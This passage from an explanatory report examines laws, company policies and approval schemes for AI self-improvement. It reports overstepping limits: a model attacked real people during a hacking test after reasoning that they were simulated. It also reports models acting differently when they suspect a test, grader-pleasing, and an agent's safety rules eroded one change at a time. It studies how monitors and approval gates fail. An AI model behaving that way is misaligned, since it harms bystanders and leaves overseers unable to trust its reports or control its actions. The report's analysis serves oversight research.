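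Whether a pause by one company makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how much it raises the risk at the others. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 18.5%. If one pauses and the others don't change their behavior, the chance falls to 14.3%. Pausing increases the overall risk only if it raises the risk at each of the other three from 5% to more than about 6.6%, perhaps because they feel less pressure to be careful.

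Anthropic's case for not pausing is stronger if it is safer than its rivals. If its own risk is 2% and theirs is 5%, the benefit of its pause disappears once their risk rises to about 5.6%. The argument therefore relies on Anthropic being unusually careful and on its presence making others more careful, and a company might easily misjudge both in its own favour. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a pause would persuade others to follow or give governments time to act.

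Anthropic still promises to delay in two circumstances. If it has or is about to have a model above the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to neglect safety would probably be greatest. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

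The other companies also make allowances for competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it admits this publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more cautious than that competitor. Google can accept weaker security than it recommends if its model is still at least as well protected as similar models elsewhere. Anthropic's policy is unusual in requiring the board and the trust to approve a risk report when a comparison with competitors is a major part of the decision to go ahead.

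### What the companies tell their models

Company thresholds do little to restrain an agent that decides to improve itself during an ordinary job. Developers instead rely on the behavior they train into their models and describe in public documents.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence the training or values of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people it answers to have forbidden or would forbid if asked. It also asks Claude not to seek power without authorisation. By late 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, limited models to goals that follow from their instructions and ruled out gathering computing power, data or credentials as an end in itself.

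In the earlier example, an agent repairing a customer's website could also edit its own memory file. Anthropic's rule requires the agent to judge whether the customer or the company running it would object to the edit. They would probably accept a note about where the website keeps its images, but not one on how to get around a permission check. Under OpenAI's rule, it matters whether the edit serves the repair or has become a separate goal. Both rules therefore address where the goal came from, which the capability thresholds do not.

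These rules give less guidance when a developer has told the agent to improve itself, because self-improvement is then its assigned goal. They also don't fully answer Omohundro's argument, in which the chess robot improves itself in order to win. A ban on gathering resources as an end in itself doesn't cover a model that gathers them to finish its task, so OpenAI must also rely on limits on what each task authorises.

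Models may not always follow such rules. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also better at staying within what it was permitted to do. But OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in every setting, partly because the model may recognise a test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

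## Laws, bills and declarations on self-improving AI

A company can rewrite its own thresholds, so critics have looked for a rule that someone else sets. Scientists, legislators and heads of government have written many texts, some of which would require human approval before an AI improves itself, but none of those is law. Most of the texts restrict AI based on how capable it is or whether it helps build its successors, and hardly any depend on who chose the goal.

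### How the demand for human approval developed

In January 2017, a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI. Under Principle 22, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity" must be subject to strict safety and control measures. The principle doesn't mention approval, and it doesn't cover a system that improves itself slowly.

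In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement at the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed several red lines, or limits that no developer should cross. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This also applied to an AI that creates a separate system of similar or greater ability.

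The word "assistance" makes the Beijing rule stricter than it first appears. If a manager approves a run and the AI then does all the work, the AI has arguably had no assistance. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code for 80 rounds without a person helping to write the changes, so it would probably have broken the rule even though people had chosen its target. The rule therefore covers improvement towards a target set by people as well as open-ended improvement. It leaves open whether one approval would be enough for all 80 rounds or whether each round would need its own.

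A softer version followed in September 2025, when Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of limits to governments, but its supporting material gives examples, including a ban on systems that can copy or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The word "significantly" would exempt small changes, and this version drops the earlier requirement for human assistance. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the first 200 or so signers included senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

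A year later, 22 leaders and ministers took up the general idea but left out self-improvement. On 21 September 2026 they signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. The call says AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". It asks for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution that could bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. None of these measures concerns who sets an AI's aims, so the word "direction" is weak evidence that the signatories meant to rule out an AI that picks its own, even though it would do so if taken literally.

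Civil-society groups responded within days. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which 22 organisations had signed by 28 September, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. The signers objected that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They wanted governments to turn those limits into one common threshold, verified by independent experts. They also wanted an authority that could make developers prove their systems safe, even for internal use. Steve Omohundro, who thought in 2009 that preventing self-improvement was hopeless, also signed. He may not have changed his mind, since limiting self-improvement for a time is a more modest aim than preventing it.

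In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) replied to the leaders on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. He repeated a request by Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once. These later texts are more urgent than the Beijing statement but cover less. Because they are about recursion, they would not cover an agent that chose its own aim, changed itself once and stopped.

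### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the possibility that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments, by default every three months, and generally report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

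Suppose a large developer gave its best model no instruction except to get better, and let it run for a month. SB 53 would require the developer to publish a plan and follow it. The developer would also have to report if the model deceived its monitors outside a test in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. But it would not need anyone's permission to start the run, and its duties would be the same if it had told the model to raise a particular score.

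The computing threshold could miss some self-improvement. The law counts computing used for later training as well as the original run, so a model that keeps retraining itself moves towards the threshold. But an agent that rewrites only its harness may become much more capable while adding almost nothing to the count.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

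European rules address self-improvement more directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control. The code lists self-improvement as a possible source of that risk, along with a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". Signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

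That last requirement is a kind of permission rule, and it applies during development, where Google's framework has a gap. However, the developer grants the permission to itself. European officials can demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines, but they don't approve individual runs. The code also doesn't distinguish between an AI that raises its score on a set measure and one that chooses its own direction.

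Some legislators who sponsored the American laws doubt that those laws are enough. In September 2026, five sponsors from New York, Illinois and California asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A JOINT STATEMENT OF STATE LEGISLATIVE SPONSORS OF FRONTIER AI SAFETY LAWS*). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was moving faster than governments could act.

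### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most sweeping federal bill on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

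The ban on such systems would be permanent. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

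Neither definition depends on how a system got its abilities, so the bill would ban a superhuman model whether it improved through a task set by humans, such as a benchmark, or without one. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and whether it covered a weaker self-improving system would depend on which traits it lists. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

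Representative Ro Khanna had already proposed something similar, the Human Control Over AI Act, which he announced in late September (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). It would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. The same agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

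This is a true requirement for human approval, which must come from a public body. The clause on core objectives also comes closer than any other bill to addressing who chooses the goal, but it probably wouldn't apply to most open-ended self-improvement. If an agent told only to get better decided to improve at reading contracts, it would have chosen its own aim without changing its core objective of getting better. The ban on recursion would stop even a self-improvement loop aimed at a benchmark that people had picked.

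The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require developers of the most powerful systems to always be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. The bill would not restrict self-improvement, so a developer could let an AI choose any aim as long as the developer could still stop it. The requirement would help against failures that people notice in time, but not against gradual drift between versions that no single test reveals.

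### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would limit self-improvement rather than ban it. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between research and development, risk reduction, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures.

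According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would also cap the share of computing that companies devote to AI that builds more capable successors. Companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

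The next day's report, The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), described these limits as powers the office could use after finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. Unlike limits that apply from the start, which work even if officials misjudge the danger, these may come late because evidence of acceleration is hard to interpret, even for people inside a company.

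A cap on the share of computing also lets the amount grow as a developer adds chips. Under a 10% cap, a developer with a million chips could use 100,000 of them for self-improvement. If it tripled its chips over the next year, it could use 300,000. The office could correct for this in its quarterly review, but it would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount steady.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring Becker's bill. He sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face and other losses of control, and The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 further incidents.

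A separate bill from Senator Jerry McNerney would pause the development of recursive self-improvement. Another of his measures would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) adds that the lawmakers' package includes safety standards and emergency plans for shutting down unsafe AI.

| Bill | Improvement towards a set task | One self-chosen change, with no recursion |
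|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Covered if the system is advanced enough | Covered if the system is advanced enough |
| Khanna | Covered if recursive | Covered only if the AI alters its core objectives, containment or shutdown controls |
| Lieu and Moran | Allowed if the developer can stop the system | Allowed if the developer can stop the system |
| Becker | Rationed when AI helps to build a more capable successor | Rationed only if the changed system counts as a successor |
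| McNerney's pause | Covered if recursive | Probably not covered |

The middle column is reassuring if most of the hazards of self-improvement remain when people set the task, because a company could not avoid the stricter bills by naming a benchmark for its AI to improve on. The last column shows where the measures do little to address worries specifically about self-chosen goals.

### What the companies have proposed

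In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree beforehand on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would change who leads the race but achieve much less than a coordinated one.

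Anthropic's promise does not constrain it until someone builds a means of verification, which the company says it will help to do. A conditional promise can still be useful, because competitors then have a reason to think they could stop without letting Anthropic take the lead. But if every laboratory made the same promise and nobody built a means of verification, they would all continue.

By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a more definite plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

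The 90-day wait would have little effect on slow development and a large effect on fast recursion. If each model helps build the next and a generation takes 180 days to build, the wait would cut the number of generations from about 2 a year to 1.4. If automation shortened the building time to 30 days, the wait would cut the number from 12 a year to 3. However short the building time became, the wait would limit development to about four generations a year. It is a sensible speed limit because it slows development most when people have the least time to react.

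Amodei's rule could fail if improvement came in small steps. A loop that produces a slightly better version every three hours might never produce one that is "much stronger" than the version before it. The law would have to compare each version with the last one that had completed the waiting period. It would also have to define "help". A model that writes test problems for its successor is helping, and so, less obviously, is one that tidies the successor's code. The rule would apply equally whether or not humans had set the task.

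OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the measure, they pointed to an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each of N pieces of text a probability p(i), its perplexity is

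exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(i) )

A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is fairly hard to dispute, but it would miss much self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by changing only its harness, so the perplexity of the model inside it stayed the same. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is worrying because there is evidence that such training can teach models to please their graders. Kaplan nonetheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

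These proposals would all regulate the pace of improvement, but none would require that only people choose the goals. But both companies have accepted more outside scrutiny than before. Brakel notes that Amodei and Altman had already proposed on-site inspectors in September.

### Whether the definitions catch too much

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw existing systems. The objection has force because today's best models match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that a model that falls short today is easy to modify. The ban might therefore apply to products that a billion people use, although its sponsors describe it as a ban on future machines.

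Some supporters might reply that this is not a mistake, because current systems have already broken out of their test environments. That position is coherent, but it needs a different public argument from one about superintelligence. Redrafting the definition would be a better reply. A legislator could borrow Anthropic's test of whether AI can replace the company's research staff, though a court would find the test hard to apply before anyone had tried replacing them.

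This difficulty is greater for bans on recursive self-improvement. If a law banned only fully autonomous self-improvement, it would affect no one today, and a company could avoid it by keeping one engineer in the process. Banning any AI contribution to the next model would put every leading laboratory in violation. Drafters will have to choose something in between, such as a limit on how many consecutive versions an AI may produce without a person's approval.

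Becker's bill avoids some of this trouble by setting a quota, so an imperfect definition would change how much computing is counted rather than make someone a criminal. Accountants would still have to classify the computing. If a model spends an hour fixing a bug in software that both serves customers and trains the next model, the company could reasonably count that hour under either use. The independent evaluators would need a rule for such cases, or companies would tend to choose whichever classification made the quota easier to meet.

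### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Licences and audits do have fixed costs. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but a start-up might have to close. Khanna's requirement for extensive liability insurance would probably also favour large companies.

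Still, an executive can benefit from a rule and be right about it. It is more useful to look at whom the rule would restrict. A mandatory wait before using a much stronger model would restrict the leading laboratory first and give those behind it time to catch up. Becker's bill would apply to only five laboratories. Khanna says he based his bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, and not on what AI executives wanted.

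Regulatory capture seems more likely in the details of the rules. Brakel warns governments not to offer companies protection from lawsuits in return for accepting oversight. A company that obeyed a weak approval rule and could no longer be sued for the consequences might have less reason to be careful than it has now.

### Rivals abroad and the problem of checking

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) criticizes Anthropic's proposal most harshly for never using the word "China." He argues that a global pause cannot be achieved without Beijing, and that China has shown interest in safeguards mainly as a way to reduce America's lead. He still thinks Anthropic is right to try.

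One reply is that eminent Chinese scientists signed the Beijing red line, so the idea has at least some supporters in China. Scher (2025) gives another in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which presented a draft treaty based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher argues that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its enemies, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would destroy the country that built it as well as its enemies, so every government has a selfish reason not to build one. This would restrain governments only if they believed it, though, and Scher concedes that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear or chemical weapons.

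Khanna and the sponsors of the Sanders bill want the United States to pursue international agreements, and Khanna would add export controls. Even without a treaty, a national law would reduce the risk from the country's own laboratories. As with a pause by one company, that benefit disappears if foreign developers respond by taking much greater risks.

Any agreement would need verification. Scher's draft would ban very large training runs, monitor medium-sized ones, and gather chips in facilities that an international agency could inspect. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town and is hard to hide. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the key components, so inspectors could track new chips as they leave the factories. His limit for unmonitored equipment is the equivalent of eight H100s, which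 cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000.

It is easier to locate chips than to determine what they are being used for. One proposal is to limit how fast separate groups of chips can exchange data. This would block large training runs, which need to exchange data constantly, but still allow chips to run finished models, which requires very little exchange. The limit would not stop an agent from rewriting its own harness, because that requires only running a model, not training one.

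Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the work that a data centre's operator reports. If the operator had falsified 300 steps and inspectors recomputed a random 1% of all recorded steps, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false step (1 − 0.99^300). A sample with no false steps would therefore be strong evidence that the records were true. It would not show whether the work was part of a forbidden loop, since fine-tuning a model to read contracts looks much the same whether a customer or the model initiated it. To enforce a rule about goals, inspectors would also have to read the agents' instructions.

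Scher's draft would also ban AI research, since better methods could otherwise make up for the missing chips. He calls verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points. This is a serious problem for any treaty on self-improvement, because a machine can do this form of AI research quickly and in private. A treaty could probably control the largest self-improvement loops but would have to tolerate some risk from small ones.

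### How much support these rules have

The best-known expression of support is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in late July 2026. They warned that they might be close to automating AI research. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for pacing development, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* later put the number of signers at more than 1,300.

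The signers know the technology well, and many stand to lose money if development slows, which makes their concern more credible. But the petition can't show what share of employees would sign it, and someone could support building the tools for a slowdown while opposing every bill described here. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute in November, is harsher and aimed at one company.

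In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split on whether governments should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more open about their work. The interviewers selected this small group, so the results can't represent the whole field, but they suggest that a researcher can take the danger seriously and still doubt that a ban is the right response.

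Public polls show more support for bans. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. It found that 63% supported prohibiting AI systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, and 60% supported outlawing AI that is smarter than people. In a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The combined figure overstates how much this majority agrees, since someone who wants proof first may be keen to have the technology.

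In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Because the question combined safety with data security, some of the 80% may have been thinking about protecting their personal data rather than about AI safety.

Samples of this size have a random error of only about two percentage points, so the wording affects the results far more than chance does. The British question is the most relevant, but it didn't mention human approval or who would choose what the AI got better at. Its literal wording would also prohibit a spam filter that retrains itself every night on messages people report, which few of the 63% can have had in mind.

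## How human approval would work and where it could fail

A rule requiring human approval has to specify what people are approving. In a self-improvement loop, they could approve the goal, a training run, each change before it is kept, or the use of a new version by customers or inside the company. Khanna's bill, for example, would license training and deployment, but an agency could grant both licences without asking about the goal.

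### Four points of approval

| What people approve | Who could sign | Evidence they would need | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The head of research and a safety officer from outside the project | A written proposal naming the ability, the test of success and the abilities that must not get worse | Improvement in a direction nobody wanted |
| The training run | The managers in charge of computing and security | The training data, the reward, the computing budget and the conditions for stopping | Bad habits that the training rewards by accident |
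| Each accepted change | An engineer who knows the code | The exact edit, with results before and after it on tests the system has not seen | Errors that build up, or a weakened evaluator |
| Release or internal use | Senior leaders, after an outside evaluation | Safety tests comparing the new version with the last one that people approved | Harm to users, or an unsafe version building the next one |

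Approving a goal takes a person little time because one decision can cover weeks of work, but the person should also approve how success is measured. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can choose an open problem and write its own scoring program without human involvement. Automated checks replace human approval. The scoring program must give the right answers on cases with known results, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third agent, which never sees the program, checks the final result. In one of three fully autonomous runs, the score still pointed the wrong way, and none of the checks caught it. A person would have had a good chance of noticing the error if they had to sign a page stating the goal and which way the score should move.

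Humans could approve the plan for each training run, which is much easier to read than the weights the run produces. However, a system that edits only its harness, the code around the model, never needs a training run. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked this way, so approving training plans would have missed everything it did.

Approving each change gives people the most control over errors that compound from one version to the next, but takes the most work. Recording every version is not a substitute for approval. In RSI-Env, for instance, the outside controller registered versions that had become worse.

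Requiring approval before a new version is used can catch gradual drift that isn't visible in any single change. The requirement has to cover use inside the company, because a version that starts work there may already be building its successor.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a company takes 30 days to produce a new version, and people spend 3 of those days on review. If AI does the other 27 days of work ten times as fast, that work takes 2.7 days and the whole cycle takes 5.7, which makes the company about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did the other work instantly, the review would still take 3 days, so the gain could not exceed tenfold.

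This is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [ (1 − p) + p/s ]

Suppose human review takes up a tenth of each improvement cycle and the rest of the cycle becomes ten times faster. Review then takes up more than half of the faster cycle, so managers will be tempted to shorten it even though it takes no longer than before. Someone who fears a very fast loop may regard the limit that review puts on its speed as a benefit.

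Reviewing every change would make the process much slower. Ten three-hour rounds take 30 hours without review, but 270 hours with a 24-hour review after each round. A single review at the end would reduce the total to 54 hours, though the reviewer would have to untangle ten changes at once.

The loop could also keep running in a sealed environment while people review earlier versions. With enough staff for eight reviews at a time, this too would take 54 hours. But if the reviewers rejected the first version, they would have to throw away the eight rounds the system had since built on it. The arrangement also makes sense only if an unapproved version can do no harm inside the sealed environment.

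Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code. Claude now also checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition, but it would be a poor replacement for people because it would have missed the other two thirds. Anthropic's staff also have far more ideas than they can pursue, so approving goals could become a bottleneck too.

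A system may need more human approval as it learns. Zhang (2026), in *From Software Factory to Solution Factory*, tested software-writing agents that could change their own scripts only by submitting written proposals to a person. Over 20 days, the number of proposals per finished task rose from 0.40 in the first project to 1.50 in the last. The later projects were smaller and one person ran all of them, so the rise may not be typical.

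The operator applied 36 of the 88 proposals and rejected none, and the other 52 were still waiting at the end. If each applied proposal had a 10% chance of deserving rejection, the chance that all 36 were sound would be about 2%. The proposals may have been unusually good, the operator may have left the doubtful ones in the queue, or the operator may have approved some that deserved rejection.

### Approval without attention

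Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company later measured this effect. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work that required them to approve an AI's commands, and in each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

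If either the testers or the automated check could have blocked a command, 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, only 6 more than with the check alone. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved.

Anthropic sells the automated check and published the study to justify making it the default, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A safety officer who approves two training runs a month is also in a very different position from a programmer facing a fiftieth approval request.

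In the company's data on ordinary use, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the figures are also consistent with the idea that people examine a few large decisions better than many small ones. That would be a reason to have people approve goals, training runs and releases rather than every change.

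### What reviewers can see

Even an attentive reviewer can judge only the available evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, studies this problem as "monitorability". Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

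In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

One such property is that models write out their reasoning when a problem is hard. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models that UK AISI had tested before. A reviewer can therefore no longer assume that a difficult decision will leave a written explanation, though this result doesn't show that Astra could work out an equally long plan of another kind without writing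 it down.

An AI's explanation of why a change is safe may be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the UK AISI hacking test it was taking. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. A reviewer should therefore ask for checkable evidence, such as logs and test results, and give little weight to the system's own explanation.

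Tests can also miss a fault that appears only when a model doesn't suspect it is being tested. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and in none of the others. Evaluators would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault if the model never suspected a test, but about 750 if it suspected one in 96% of runs.

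That is close to the worst case, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how those choices changed. A clean result should reassure the person signing the release much less if the model behaved better because it suspected a test than if it only became more cautious about odd instructions.

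UK AISI still finds monitoring valuable, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The institute interviewed 25 experts for an earlier report in May 2026. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the report's conclusion that current methods largely work but rely on features of today's models that may not last. An approval procedure that depends on reading a model's reasoning would therefore need to be rechecked with each new generation of models.

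### Changes that look harmless one at a time

A reviewer may understand every change and still approve a dangerous series of them. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) examines this risk using an agent whose harness had four overlapping rules against using other people's login details. Removing one rule makes almost no difference in tests because the others still prevent misuse. In one run, an automated gate checked every relevant test in its batch for misuse and still accepted the removal of three rules, one after another. The agent then misused login details in only 2.5% of runs with its original model, but in 57.5% when the researchers put a weaker model in the same harness.

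A larger test can make this worse. Safety rules often make an agent less successful at its tasks, so removing one produces a real gain, which a larger test detects more reliably. In one comparison, where a safeguard reduced task success by the same amount throughout, all six harnesses stayed protected when the gate used 20 tasks, but all six lost their protection when it used 40.

These gates were automatic, but an engineer judging each edit by its test results would have had the same evidence and might well have approved the same edits. The study by So and colleagues found two remedies that worked: forbidding changes to the safety rules, or testing what would happen if each remaining rule failed. Reviewers could also compare every proposal with the last version that people approved in full, which would make three missing rules much harder to overlook.

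Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs an update that is an improvement only if the gate rejects it. Few real updates would have that form, so we can't infer much from the theorem about how often a good gate would make mistakes. The theorem also allows for a gate that never accepts a bad update, since a gate could reject everything. Developers therefore have to choose between risking some bad updates and losing some good ones, and losing some good ones seems much better.

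A gate that checks updates against a limited test can correctly detect whether each one raises the test score. But Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the system's true quality. A manager who approves each version because its score went up would provide no protection against this decline.

### Research done jointly

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes a larger role for people. Weston and Foerster, who worked at Meta's AI research laboratory, want developers to build AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. People and AI would jointly identify problems, create benchmarks, design and run experiments, and analyse errors. They would also develop safety methods and the values that an AI should follow.

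Weston and Foerster expect AI to improve faster if people and AI do the research together than if AI works autonomously, because the two currently have different strengths. They also expect collaboration to make the research easier to understand and steer. An AI that works alone may pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" without regard for human needs. Researchers already work with AI, but Weston and Foerster argue that AI's skill at collaboration has so far been a by-product of general progress. They think this skill would improve faster if developers measured it and trained for it, as they did with coding.

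The proposal addresses the problem of uninformed approval, because a researcher who helped choose the question and design the experiment knows far more about the result than someone who is only asked to approve a finished change. But that researcher may have become attached to the project, so a colleague who did not work on it should probably make the final decision.

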